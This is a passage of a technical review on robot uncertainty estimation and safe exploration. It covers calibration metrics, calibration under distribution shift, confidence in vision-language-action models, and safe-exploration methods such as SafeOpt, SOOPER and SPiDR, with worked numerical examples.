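| Confidence range | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.010 |
| 70–90% | 300 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 |
| 90–100% | 600 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.030 |

The ECE is 0.055. It combines underconfidence in the first row with overconfidence in the other two, although overconfidence is usually more dangerous for a robot. It also depends on the choice of bins, and Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) warn in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that it can be unreliable on small test sets.

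More seriously, overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a bin. Suppose a detector assigns 95% confidence to every answer, and correctly classifies all of 950 walls but misclassifies all of 50 glass doors. Its accuracy is 95%, so its ECE is zero. A second detector makes the same mistakes but assigns 99% confidence to its answers about walls and 1% to its answers about doors. Its ECE is slightly worse, at 0.01, but only its confidence scores would let the robot tell that the answers about doors are unreliable.

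The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. It ranks the two detectors correctly, with 0.0475 for the first and 0.0001 for the second.

### What happens when conditions change

The most common fix for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single number T before the softmax. Engineers choose T using held-out data, and a T above 1 lowers the model's confidence without changing the predicted class. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues tested this and other methods on increasingly corrupted images. Gillis and Trappenberg call the study the canonical demonstration that ensembles degrade most gradually, and cite it as evidence that calibrated models can still be confidently wrong when conditions change.

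Zamyatin and colleagues repeated the test in 2026, using clean and severely corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

| Method | Clean: accuracy / ECE | Corrupted: accuracy / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% / 0.034 | 55.8% / 0.323 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% / 0.021 | 57.8% / 0.251 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% / 0.007 | 57.5% / 0.206 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% / 0.032 | 54.7% / 0.308 |

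The deep ensemble was still the best calibrated, but its calibration error had grown about thirtyfold. If all of that error was overconfidence, the ensemble was about 78% confident on average but right 57.5% of the time.

Artificial corruption may not represent real changes well, so Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural changes, such as new medical scanners and new locations for wildlife cameras. Ensembles again improved calibration under old and new conditions. Models that started from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, were also better calibrated than those trained from scratch.

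Adding some unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration data, about a tenth as many as the ordinary images, helped single models. This often made ensembles worse; they did better under changed conditions when each network was calibrated separately before averaging. Improving calibration under changed conditions often made it worse under the original ones, so an engineer may have to choose which matters more.

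*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) shows why temperature scaling alone is not enough. On satellite images with heavy simulated cloud, the ECE was 0.403 with scaling and 0.400 without it, because the temperature had been fitted on clear images. A Gaussian-process output layer roughly halved the overconfidence at similar accuracy. A warehouse robot calibrated only in daylight could have the same problem at night, although none of these three studies used images from a moving robot.

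### Confidence in vision-language-action models

For a robot that follows instructions, a useful confidence estimate predicts whether the robot will complete the task. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether the probabilities a vision-language-action (VLA) model assigns to its own actions can provide this estimate. Models like OpenVLA choose one of a fixed set of values for each of seven action dimensions, such as the movement of the arm along one axis. Zollo and Zemel used the average probability of the chosen values as the model's confidence that it would succeed. Training doesn't guarantee that this works, because a model can be confident in its next movement and still fail the task.

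Four models each made 500 attempts at every group of tasks in LIBERO, a simulator of household manipulation, with confidence measured before the robot moved. Across 22 combinations of model and task group, including compressed versions of OpenVLA, the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and success rate, ranged from 0.046 to 0.381. The worst result was for OpenVLA on a group of tasks where it succeeded 53% of the time. If all of that error was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 91%. NORA had an ECE of 0.210 on another group, where it succeeded 96% of the time. Because confidence cannot exceed 100%, overconfidence can account for at most 0.04 of this, so most of NORA's error was underconfidence.

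Calibration improved until about halfway through a task, then levelled off or worsened. Zollo and Zemel point out that after an irreversible mistake, such as knocking over a bottle, the policy may still assign a high probability to its next movement.

Two simple methods reduced calibration error in some tests. The first averages the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction, while the robot still acts on the original. On one group of tasks, this reduced OpenVLA's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.088 to 0.053, but it made little difference for the other three models. The second, action-wise Platt scaling, uses the outcomes of earlier attempts to fit a separate correction curve for each action dimension. It reduced the error by nearly 20% at best, compared with fitting a single curve to the overall confidence. All of these tests were in simulation and mostly on familiar kinds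 of tasks.

Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, calibrated confidence over the whole attempt. They showed that the best possible estimate at each moment is the policy's value function, which here means the probability of eventual success from the current situation. Temporal-difference learning, an existing reinforcement learning method, learns this function by adjusting each estimate towards the next one, and the last estimate towards the actual outcome. On simulated and real-robot data, this form of calibration improved on earlier methods. It also made single-step action probabilities a competitive measure of confidence, which they were not in recent studies that calibrated them in other ways.

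### Adding epistemic uncertainty after training

None of these confidence scores separates lack of knowledge from other reasons for failure. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies the variance split to robot actions, but notes that computing it exactly over all plausible network weights is intractable for such large models. Even a two-member ensemble requires training and running a second VLA model.

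Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, avoided this by applying the Gaussian-process variance formula to the latents of an already trained model, SmolVLA. They used the training demonstrations as the inputs Z and left the model unchanged. They tried one version with latents from the part of the model that processes images and language, and another with latents from the part that generates actions.

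On ten LIBERO tasks, the image-and-language version predicted which tasks the robot would fail about as well as the disagreement between two policies did, with rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.75. It scored 500 starting situations in 0.8 minutes of computing time, compared with 38.8 minutes for the two-policy score. When Keller and colleagues used the image-and-language score to choose 75 new demonstrations for training, the robot's success rate reached 65.7%, compared with 61.9% for the two-policy score and 54.7% for random choice. Each method had only three training runs, so the difference between the image-and-language and two-policy results is not conclusive.

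However, counting the training demonstrations for each task gave a correlation of 0.82. The test therefore mostly measured how well a score reflected which tasks the training data covered. Keller and colleagues used the AUROC to measure how well a score distinguishes situations within one task. The AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success. The three scores reached only 0.55 to 0.61, where 0.5 is chance.

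They then changed the lighting, the camera position, the wording of the instruction and other inputs. Here the AUROC measures how well a score separates altered from normal starting scenes. It averaged 0.86 for the version that reads the action part, 0.81 for the image-and-language version and 0.80 for two-policy disagreement. The image-and-language version could not detect a 3-centimetre error in the reported position of the arm. Unfamiliar inputs were also not always dangerous. Mild camera noise raised one of the scores without any observed loss of success, while a blacked-out wrist camera made the robot fail every attempt. These experiments were also entirely in simulation.

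### Ensembles that agree and are wrong

The members of an ensemble share their training data and usually their design, so they can make the same mistakes. For example, five detectors trained without pictures of glass doors may all fail to detect a glass door.

*Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025) used synthetic data rather than camera images to measure how closely a five-network ensemble's uncertainty tracked its error. The rank correlation between the two was 0.83 when the new data differed strongly from the training data. It dropped to about 0.04 when the difference was moderate or mild, probably because the networks had converged to nearly the same solution. For Monte Carlo dropout, the correlation was lower than the ensemble's when the difference was strong (0.45), but higher when it was moderate (0.21) or mild (0.42).

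Averaging several networks improved calibration in nearly every comparison on the image benchmarks, but an ensemble can be better calibrated than a single network and still miss the same glass door. Distance scores and Gaussian processes don't depend on disagreement between networks, so they may catch errors that all the networks share, provided that the latents separate the unfamiliar object from familiar ones. Strong disagreement between networks is a good reason for a robot to slow down, but agreement is much weaker evidence that it is safe to continue.

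### Whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated

Several studies question whether the aleatoric and epistemic estimates measure different things. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that the two were so strongly correlated on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, that they hardly measured different things, though some correlation is unavoidable on this dataset. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) tested the entropy formula and one alternative, and concluded that neither separates the two kinds of uncertainty.

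Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty may be harder to separate in large pretrained models. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.985 between estimates of the two for a pretrained model, compared with 0.312 for one trained from scratch. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) normally start from pretrained models, so they may have the same problem.

Mutual information also has mathematical flaws. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) notes that it is not highest under complete ignorance. Suppose the networks in a large ensemble give every probability of an obstacle from 0% to 100% equally often, as if they knew nothing. The mutual information is then about 0.28 bits. If half of them say 0% and the other half 100%, it is 1 bit. The paper prefers to split uncertainty using the variance of each class's probability and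 describes this method as free of such flaws. In this example, however, the variance is also higher for the divided ensemble, at 0.25 compared with 0.08 for the evenly spread one.

Gillis and Trappenberg go further and call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variation can count as either, depending on the model and the information it receives. For example, uncertainty about the distance to the blurred pallet in the first section is aleatoric for a robot with one camera, but not for an engineer who can add a laser scanner.

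*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) accepts that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty often do not separate cleanly, but defends mutual information because it has worked in practice for choosing training data and flagging unfamiliar inputs. Both uses mainly require ranking inputs, so the exact amount of each kind of uncertainty matters less. A robot deciding whether to brake may not need to distinguish the two, since both are reasons to slow down, but an engineer needs the distinction to decide what to fix. *Measuring Orthogonality* warns that strong regularization, a common way to prevent overfitting, can make epistemic uncertainty show up as aleatoric. This could lead an engineer to buy a better camera when the detector needs more training images of glass doors.

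## Exploring outward from what is known to be safe

A robot can also use uncertainty estimates while it is still learning, to decide which experiments are safe enough to try. The stopping robot in the first section did something similar when it braked early on an unfamiliar floor and braked later once it knew the floor's grip. The methods in this section likewise start from a small range of behaviour known to be safe. They bound how badly untested behaviour could turn out, and try only what would be safe in the worst case within those bounds. Each trial narrows the bounds, so the safe range can grow.

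### SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that looks for a machine's best setting while avoiding any setting that scores below a threshold h. The score f(x) of a setting x is unknown beforehand, and each trial gives one noisy measurement of it. The user must supply at least one safe setting and a Lipschitz constant L, the most the score can change per unit of distance between two settings.

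A Gaussian process, described in the previous section, predicts a score μ and a standard deviation σ for every setting. SafeOpt turns these into an interval, μ ± √β·σ, where a larger β means more caution. It also intersects each new interval with the earlier ones, so the intervals never widen. Write l(x) and u(x) for the lower and upper ends. SafeOpt then works with three sets:

- **Safe set:** every setting x′ for which l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, where x is a setting already in the safe set and d is the distance between the two.
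- **Expanders:** safe settings that would add something to the safe set if they scored as high as u(x).
- **Maximizers:** safe settings that could still be the best, because u(x) is at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set.

The next trial uses whichever expander or maximizer has the widest interval.

Suppose an engineer is tuning the gain of the stopping robot's brake controller in steps of 0.1. Each stop receives a score for smoothness and accuracy, and a score below 4 means that the robot might bump the obstacle, so h = 4. The engineer assumes that one step changes the score by at most 1 point, which makes L = 10. After several trials at a gain of 0.5, the intervals might look like this:

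| Gain | Score interval | Maximizer | Expander |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.5 to 4.9 | No | No |
| 0.5 | 5.5 to 6.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.6 | 4.8 to 7.4 | Yes | Yes |

The gain 0.5 scores at least 5.5, so 0.4 and 0.6, which are one step away, score at least 4.5 and are safe. The gains 0.3 and 0.7 are two steps away and might score only 3.5, so they are not yet in the safe set. SafeOpt tries 0.6 next because its interval is the widest. If the result narrows that interval to 6.2–7.0, then 0.7 must score at least 5.2 and 0.8 at least 4.2, and both join the safe set. If the interval narrows to 4.8–5.3 instead, the safe set stays the same.

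Sui and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe and SafeOpt eventually finds a setting within ε of the best one it can safely reach. They also tested a simpler rule that always tries the safe setting with the highest upper bound. It sometimes got stuck because it never tried the low-scoring settings at the edge of the safe set that would have let it expand that set to include better ones.

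### Tuning a real quadrotor

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) applies SafeOpt to a small commercial drone. The algorithm tuned two gains of the controller that moves the drone along one horizontal axis, choosing from 10,000 combinations. In each experiment the drone had five seconds to move 1 metre, and the score depended on its tracking error and control effort. The safety threshold must be somewhat below the starting controller's score, or no neighbouring combination can count as safe.

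In 30 experiments, SafeOpt found a much smoother and faster controller and never tried a combination that scored below the threshold. Ordinary Bayesian optimization uses the same kind of model without a safety rule. It would have started with the most uncertain combination, which makes the drone unstable.

However, the proof does not cover these flights. Sui and colleagues' theorem requires β = 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ), where B limits the complexity of the score function, t is the trial number, and γ measures how much can be learned about the function from t trials. With B = 1, γ = 1, δ = 0.05 and t = 30, the interval must extend about 280 standard deviations to each side. Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2. A tighter bound in Vignola and colleagues' paper gives about 4 with the same values, which is much closer to 2, although the required width grows with γ as trials accumulate.

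The quadrotor experiment also treated a good score as a sign of safety, since an unstable drone should score badly. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extended SafeOpt to several separate constraints, so an engineer can, for example, limit speed or tilt regardless of the effect on performance.

### From settings to states

SafeOpt treats each trial as a fresh start. But when a robot is moving, each action leads to a new state, from which the robot may be unable to recover. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) therefore defines safety as the ability to return to a target state, such as a pendulum balanced upright. The states from which a policy can return the system to the target form that policy's region of attraction.

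They found such a region using a Lyapunov function v, which works like height in a bowl with the target at the bottom. If the policy moves the system downhill from every state below some height, the system stays below that height. With a learned model the next state is uncertain, so the algorithm checks the highest value v might take there. Suppose v is currently 5 and the model predicts 4.2 for the next step. If the uncertainty is 0.5, the worst case is 4.7 and the step still goes downhill. If it is 1.0, the worst case is 5.2 and the policy fails the test in this state.

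The test for an exploratory action is milder. The action may go uphill as long as its worst-case outcome stays inside the region, because the current policy can then bring the system back. Among the actions that pass, the algorithm tries the one whose outcome is most uncertain, then updates the model and looks for a policy with a larger region. Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that, with high probability, no experiment leaves the true region of attraction. They also proved that the algorithm eventually explores about as much as one that already knew the dynamics inside the safe region to a chosen accuracy.

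In simulation, the algorithm trained a neural network to balance a pendulum, starting from a policy based on a model that underestimated the pendulum's mass and ignored friction. The safe region grew considerably over 50 data points, and the pendulum never fell. The practical version again set the interval at 2 standard deviations, which gives high confidence for each state separately but not for all states at once.

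The algorithm also has to check a grid of states. A pendulum has two state variables, so 100 values for each give 10,000 grid points. At the same resolution, a flying drone with 12 state variables would need 10²⁴.

*ActSafe* avoids the grid by returning to the constrained Markov decision process and its cost budget. It learns a probabilistic model of the dynamics and plans optimistically about what it might discover but pessimistically about cost. It comes with a proof that it stays safe during learning and finds a near-optimal policy in finite time, and a practical version learns from images. However, it explores without regard to reward before learning the task, so the robot may perform poorly for many episodes.

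### How SOOPER decides when to fall back

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) proposes SOOPER, a method that learns the task while exploring. It starts with a safe but low-performing fallback policy, which may come from a simulator or recorded data. As long as switching to the fallback would still keep the robot safe, the robot follows a learned policy meant to perform better.

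After each episode, SOOPER fits a model that predicts the next state with a mean μₙ and an epistemic uncertainty σₙ. It treats a dynamics function f as plausible if |f − μₙ| ≤ βₙσₙ and earlier data have not ruled f out. More data should shrink the set of plausible functions.

**Pessimistic cost.** SOOPER needs to know how much the fallback policy might cost under the worst plausible model. Searching through all the models is intractable, so it simulates only the mean model and adds a penalty for uncertainty at every step:

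Q(s, u) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( c(sₜ, uₜ) + λ‖σₙ(sₜ, uₜ)‖ ) ].

Here the robot takes action u in state s and then follows the fallback policy. If λ is large enough, this sum is at least as high as the cost under the worst plausible model.

Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of the learned policy's proposed action. If the sum is below the budget d, the robot takes that action. Otherwise, the fallback policy chooses the action. For example, suppose the budget is 1, there is no discounting, and the robot has already incurred a cost of 0.4. If the model predicts a further cost of 0.25 and the uncertainty penalties add 0.4, the total is 1.05, so the fallback policy takes over. If later data reduce the penalties to 0.1, the total is 0.75 and the robot can take the same action.

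**Imagined rollouts.** SOOPER trains the learned policy inside its own model, where a crash does no damage. An imagined run ends as soon as the switch to the fallback would trigger, and the policy receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the fallback would earn from there. If the fallback would earn 4 points and another route would earn 9 without triggering the switch, training favours the other route. This removes the cost constraint from the training problem, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can solve it without a Lagrange multiplier.

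**Exploration bonus.** The learned policy also earns extra reward in proportion to σₙ. Part of this bonus encourages the usual search for better behaviour among the policies already known to be safe. The rest encourages the robot to gather data that would prove more policies safe, even where the model predicts little reward, because the best policy may not be among those the robot can certify at first.

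### What the two SOOPER theorems guarantee

Wendl and colleagues' first theorem is a safety guarantee. If the assumptions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode.

The second theorem concerns performance during learning, whereas *ActSafe*'s guarantee covers only the policy at the end. Cumulative regret is the total reward the robot loses, over all episodes, compared with the best safe policy. It grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, multiplied by a factor that depends on how hard the dynamics are to learn. Leaving that factor aside, four times as many episodes would only double the total, so the average shortfall per episode would halve.

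The safety theorem needs a very large uncertainty penalty. Its formula is

λ = C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n)β/σ,

where n is the number of state variables, σ the noise in the dynamics and C at least the highest cost of a single step. For a robot with four state variables, a discount factor of 0.99, β = 2, σ = 0.1 and C = 1, λ is 5,940. An uncertainty of 0.001 at a single step would then add almost 6 to the estimated cost, and a robot with a budget of 1 would hardly ever leave its fallback policy. A smaller penalty makes learning practical but gives up the proof.

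### Simulated tasks and a race car

Wendl and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process in their theory with an ensemble of neural networks and used the networks' disagreement as σₙ. They first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks in which the fallback policy came from a simulator with the wrong dynamics. SOOPER kept the measured cost within the limit throughout training on all five. Its final reward was at least as high as that of every other method that stayed within the limit, including a Lagrangian learner and SAILR, an earlier method that also switches to a backup policy. Each cost figure was an average over 128 runs, so an individual run could have exceeded the limit.

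In another simulation, SOOPER had to swing up a pole on a moving cart using only small greyscale images. It again stayed within the limit and came close to the best possible reward. An encoder pretrained on a version of the task with different dynamics compressed the images, so the test shows that the method can work on latents if the encoder already captures what matters for the task.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that receives 60 commands per second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them, despite delays in its controls and in the motion-capture system that measured its position. Its fallback policy came from a physics simulator. Averaged over five training runs with different random seeds, SOOPER roughly doubled the fallback policy's reward and kept the cost within the limit throughout.

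This is encouraging because the learning took place on a real machine, where simulator errors matter. But with only five runs, even if all of them stayed within the limit, the true failure rate could be as high as 45% of training runs at the 95% confidence level.

### Checking a policy against sampled models

Before training begins, Vignola and colleagues' method, Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning, draws a set of dynamics models that fit prior knowledge about the robot. Before each episode, it restricts the models' predictions to the range allowed by the data so far, and accepts only a policy that keeps the cost within a slightly reduced budget in every model. The robot then runs that policy for the whole episode without switching. If one of the sampled models is close enough to the real dynamics, the real cost also stays within the full budget.

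The method also handles exploration differently, by requiring each policy to visit states and actions whose uncertainty adds up to at least a set minimum, rather than adding a bonus to the reward. If the policy with the highest predicted reward already meets this requirement, the robot follows it. Training stops when no safe policy can meet the requirement, because little remains to be learned. Vignola and colleagues proved that every policy used during training stays within the budget with high probability, and that training ends after finitely many episodes with a near-optimal policy.

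Sampling is easier than finding the worst model, but the proof requires many samples. For an episode of 100 steps with four state variables, noise of 0.1, a maximum cost of 1 per step and a safety margin of 1, one sample would have to match the true dynamics everywhere to within 0.000005. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the required number can be large and report that far fewer samples were enough in practice.

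In two simulated swing-up tasks, their method stayed within the limit in every episode, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded it in both tasks. On a race car controlled at 60 Hz, an ensemble version started from recorded real driving, improved on its initial policy and stayed within the limit over three training runs. Checking only the average led to higher costs here too. This comparison is the clearest evidence in these studies that the uncertainty estimate contributes to safety, since the two versions differ in little else.

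### Barrier functions learned during training

Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, limit the probability of ever entering an unsafe state instead of the expected cost. Their method, KBSE, learns a barrier function B along with the policy. B has to be at most η at the start and at least ν in every unsafe state, and its expected rise per step may not exceed c. A known theorem then gives

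P(reaching an unsafe state within T steps) ≤ (η + cT)/ν.

With η = 0.02, ν = 1, c = 0.0002 and T = 1,000, the probability of failure is at most 22%. If c is 0.001, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless, so the barrier's expected rise per step must be very small over a long episode. KBSE estimates this rise with kernels, the similarity functions behind Gaussian processes, and adds a margin that shrinks as data accumulate.

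KBSE does not keep the robot safe during training. It starts with a random policy, and the published algorithm corrects an action only when the robot is already in an unsafe state. The table gives results for five of the seven simulated tasks.

| Task | Training steps | Violations | Share of training by which 90% had occurred | Certified probability of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 200,000 | 24 | 7% | 97.2% |
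| Humanoid | 1,000,000 | 923 | 21% | 87.2% |
| Walker | 600,000 | 7,289 | 27% | 91.5% |
| Mountain car | 50,000 | 342 | 82% | 57.2% |
| Four-legged "ant" | 600,000 | 105,113 | 53% | 72.9% |

The ant was in violation at more than one in six steps. Majumdar and colleagues note that violations became rarer later in training, but while this decline is clear for the first three tasks, it is barely present for the mountain car. If the mountain car's violations had been spread evenly, 90% of them would have occurred in the first 90% of training.

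The trained policies did better, with no violations in tests on five of the seven tasks. On the ant, they earned about four times the reward of the best Lagrangian learner. The published formula for c takes the lowest value over all states, but the condition has to hold in every state. Unless the formula is a misprint, the true probabilities of safety could be lower than the certified ones.

### How realistic the assumptions are

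All these guarantees assume that the unknown function is smooth, and most require a known limit, L, on how fast it can change. In the brake example, the engineer assumed that one step in gain changes the score by at most 1 point. If the true limit is 2.5 points, the gain of 0.6 might score only 3.0, and SafeOpt would still have tried it. With the correct limit, SafeOpt would have stayed at 0.5 until it could show that this gain scores at least 6.5. Setting L too low is therefore dangerous, but setting it too high can stop learning. Trials inside the safe set cannot establish the correct value, because the score may fall more steeply outside it.

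*Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* lists the need to set L among the main weaknesses of earlier methods, along with their reliance on a finite grid of options. The quadrotor version did not use L, but the engineers had to choose a length scale for its kernel by hand, and this plays a similar role. Some robots also behave in ways that are not smooth. A wheel that rolls from concrete onto ice loses most of its grip at once, and no reasonable value of L can describe that change.

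The methods also need calibrated models, meaning that the true dynamics lie within the stated bounds. A Gaussian process meets this condition if its kernel suits the dynamics. There is no proof that the ensembles used on the race cars meet it, and the previous section showed that all members of an ensemble can make the same mistake. If they all predict that a patch of ice will behave like ordinary floor, SOOPER's penalty stays small and the switch does not trigger.

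SOOPER also needs a safe starting policy to use as a fallback. This policy has to stay within the budget under every model that is plausible before training begins, so if it comes from a simulator, someone has to know how far the simulator can be from reality. The theory also assumes that, from any state, the fallback's expected future cost is no higher than the best policy's. Braking may nearly satisfy this assumption for a slow wheeled robot in an empty corridor, but a drone has no equally simple way to stop.

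Finally, SOOPER and Vignola and colleagues' method learn in episodes and assume that the robot returns to a suitable starting state after each one. On a test track, a person can carry the car back, but a warehouse robot that gets stuck behind a shelf has no such reset. If it starts its next attempt from there, the guarantee no longer applies. Both groups describe learning without resets as an open problem.

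### Why collisions remain possible

Even when every assumption holds, SOOPER and the method of Vignola and colleagues limit only the expected cost. Suppose a collision costs 1, the budget is 0.1, and the learned policy proposes driving close past a tyre, with a 5% chance of hitting it and no risk afterwards. The expected cost is 0.05, so SOOPER allows the move. If the car hits the tyre, the cost so far rises to 1 and the fallback policy drives for the rest of the episode, but only after the collision. The cost resets to zero for the next episode, so over 1,000 such episodes the car would hit the tyre about 50 times.

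The same thing can happen on a real track. In Vignola and colleagues' race-car experiment, the cost was the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions with the obstacle, so any budget above zero allows some contact. Discounting loosens the limit further, as the first section showed.

Setting SOOPER's budget to zero would not help, because the robot would follow its fallback policy forever. The switch allows a learned action only if the estimated total cost is below the budget, and a total of non-negative costs cannot be below zero. The theory also assumes Gaussian noise, under which an arbitrarily large disturbance has some small probability, so no policy could completely rule out a collision that a strong enough push can cause. Wendl and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues both leave constraints on individual states to future work.

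### Safe regions out of reach

A method that only takes safe steps can also miss good behaviour that lies beyond an unsafe gap. In the brake example, suppose gains up to 0.8 are safe, 0.9 and 1.0 make the brakes judder dangerously, and 1.1 is safe and the best of all. SafeOpt can never certify 1.1 because it would first have to certify the gains in between. Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt with the best setting it can safely reach and do not promise the best one overall.

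Vignola and colleagues' theorem has the same limit for whole policies. It covers only policies that can be reached from a safe starting policy along a continuous path of safe policies. A larger safety margin can put more policies out of reach by closing a narrow passage between two regions. SOOPER's theorem guarantees the best safe policy overall without this condition, but it relies on the much stronger assumption that, from every state, the fallback is at least as safe as the best policy.

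Adding another adjustable setting sometimes lets the search get around the gap. For example, if softer brake pads remove the judder, the engineer can raise the gain with soft pads fitted and then go back to the hard ones. SafeOpt also accepts several starting points, so the engineer could give it 1.1 as a second safe setting. Someone would first have to establish that 1.1 is safe without trying it blindly on the real robot, for instance by testing it in a simulator.

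## Simulation, demonstrations and human supervision as substitutes for risky trials

Most people who build capable robots use a simulator. They also train robots to copy people, or let them learn on real hardware with someone ready to take over. These approaches usually have weaker guarantees than SafeOpt or SOOPER, but they work with cameras and very large neural networks.

### Domain randomization and the gap between simulator and robot

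A robot can crash in simulation without damaging any hardware, but no simulator matches the real machine exactly. Engineers call this mismatch the sim-to-real gap and usually address it with domain randomization. They draw many values for properties such as friction, mass and motor strength from plausible ranges, give each simulated copy of the robot its own values, and train one policy on all the copies. They hope the real robot will resemble something the policy has already handled.

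With a cost budget, the policy has to keep its average cost across the copies within d, so it can meet the budget and still fail in the few most dangerous copies. Suppose the stopping robot trains on 100 simulated floors. On 95 of them it can brake at 2 m/s² or more, and on the other five at only 1 m/s². A policy that starts to brake 1 metre from the obstacle at 2 m/s collides on those five floors. It averages 0.05 collisions per episode, which is within a budget of 0.1, but it would collide every time if the real floor were as slippery as those five.

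The gap between simulation and reality can also come from something that every randomised copy of the simulator lacks. For example, a simulator that doesn't model tyre forces cannot produce a skid, whatever parameter values the engineers draw.

### SPiDR: a penalty where simulators disagree

As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, derived a limit on how much worse the real cost can be:

C_real ≤ C_sim + γL/(1 − γ) · E[D].

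C_sim is the average cost in simulation, D is the distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, and L is an upper limit on how fast the expected future cost changes between nearby states. With γ = 0.99 and L = 1, an average distance of 0.01 could add almost 1 to the real cost.

Calculating D requires data from the real robot, so SPiDR uses the disagreement between simulators instead. At each step, it tries the same action in n simulators with different settings and adds up the variances of the predicted next states. It then trains on the cost c + λv, where v is this sum and λ is a weight. The training can use any constrained reinforcement learning algorithm.

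Suppose every simulated floor allows at least 1 m/s² of braking. If the robot brakes at 1 m/s², all the simulators predict the same speed. If it brakes as hard as it can for 0.1 seconds from 2 m/s, simulators that allow 1, 2 and 3 m/s² predict speeds of 1.9, 1.8 and 1.7 m/s. The variance of these predictions is about 0.007, so with λ = 60 this step adds a penalty of about 0.4. Training therefore favours a policy that brakes early and gently over one that relies on grip the real floor may not have.

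As and colleagues proved that a policy trained with a penalty at least as large as the true worst-case gap stays within the budget on the real robot. To justify using the simulators' disagreement instead, they assumed that the real dynamics lie close to the average of the randomized simulators. Their bound includes a term for the remaining mismatch, and adding simulators does not shrink it. As with SOOPER's ensemble, the penalty stays small if all the simulators share a mistake, such as leaving out the skid.

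The hardware tests ran policies trained only in simulation on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. The car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The Go1 had to follow speed commands, and each step in which any joint entered the outermost 25% of its range counted as one violation. In five trials on the car and ten on the Go1, SPiDR stayed within the safety limit. Plain domain randomization met the limit in simulation but far exceeded it on both real machines.

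The added caution barely reduced performance. The two methods did about equally well on the Go1, and SPiDR earned more reward on the car because the other policies often overshot the goal. RAMU, an earlier robust method, followed the commands in about 12% of the Go1 trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed all of them. However, RAMU was trained without domain randomization, which As and colleagues think is the main reason it failed.

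Simpler fixes did not work. In a simulated version of the car task, widening the range of one throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 left the cost over the budget. On the real car, As and colleagues trained with a budget of zero, but the algorithm never found a policy that met the constraint.

SPiDR still needs some real trials to perform well. As and colleagues recommend starting with a large λ on the real robot and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first run is safe only if the starting λ is large enough, and choosing that value requires some knowledge of the simulator's accuracy. Unlike SPiDR, SOOPER learns on the real robot, where it can improve on a fallback policy trained in simulation.

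### Practising inside a generated video

A physics simulator needs someone to model every object in it. A world model, which learns from data to predict what the robot will observe after an action, avoids some of this work. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses one to train a vision-language-action model (VLA). Its world model is a video generator, fine-tuned for each group of tasks on 1,500 trajectories from a conventional simulator, half of them with collisions. Training repeats four steps:

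1. The VLA makes 16 attempts at a task from the same starting image.
2. The world model generates the video that each attempt would produce, eight control steps at a time.
3. One network scores every frame for task success, and another estimates the probability of touching an obstacle at every step. The cost of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities.
4. A Lagrangian update, with a budget of 0.2, favours attempts with more reward and less cost than the group's average.

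The main measure was safe success, which means completing the task without touching an obstacle. In simulation, *SafeDojo* reached 53.25%, compared with 45.00% for SafeVLA's training method on the same starting model. Most of this lead came from completing more tasks. Averaged over the 16 tasks, *SafeDojo*'s robot touched an obstacle in 27% of attempts and SafeVLA's in 29%. With obstacles in places not used in training, safe success was 49.62% for *SafeDojo* and 49.50% for SafeVLA, and their robots touched obstacles in 26% and 24% of attempts, respectively.

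The difference was much larger on real Franka robot arms, with ten attempts at each of five tasks.

| Method | Task success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|
| *SafeDojo* | 76% | 70% |
| WoVR, a world-model method without a safety cost | 66% | 22% |
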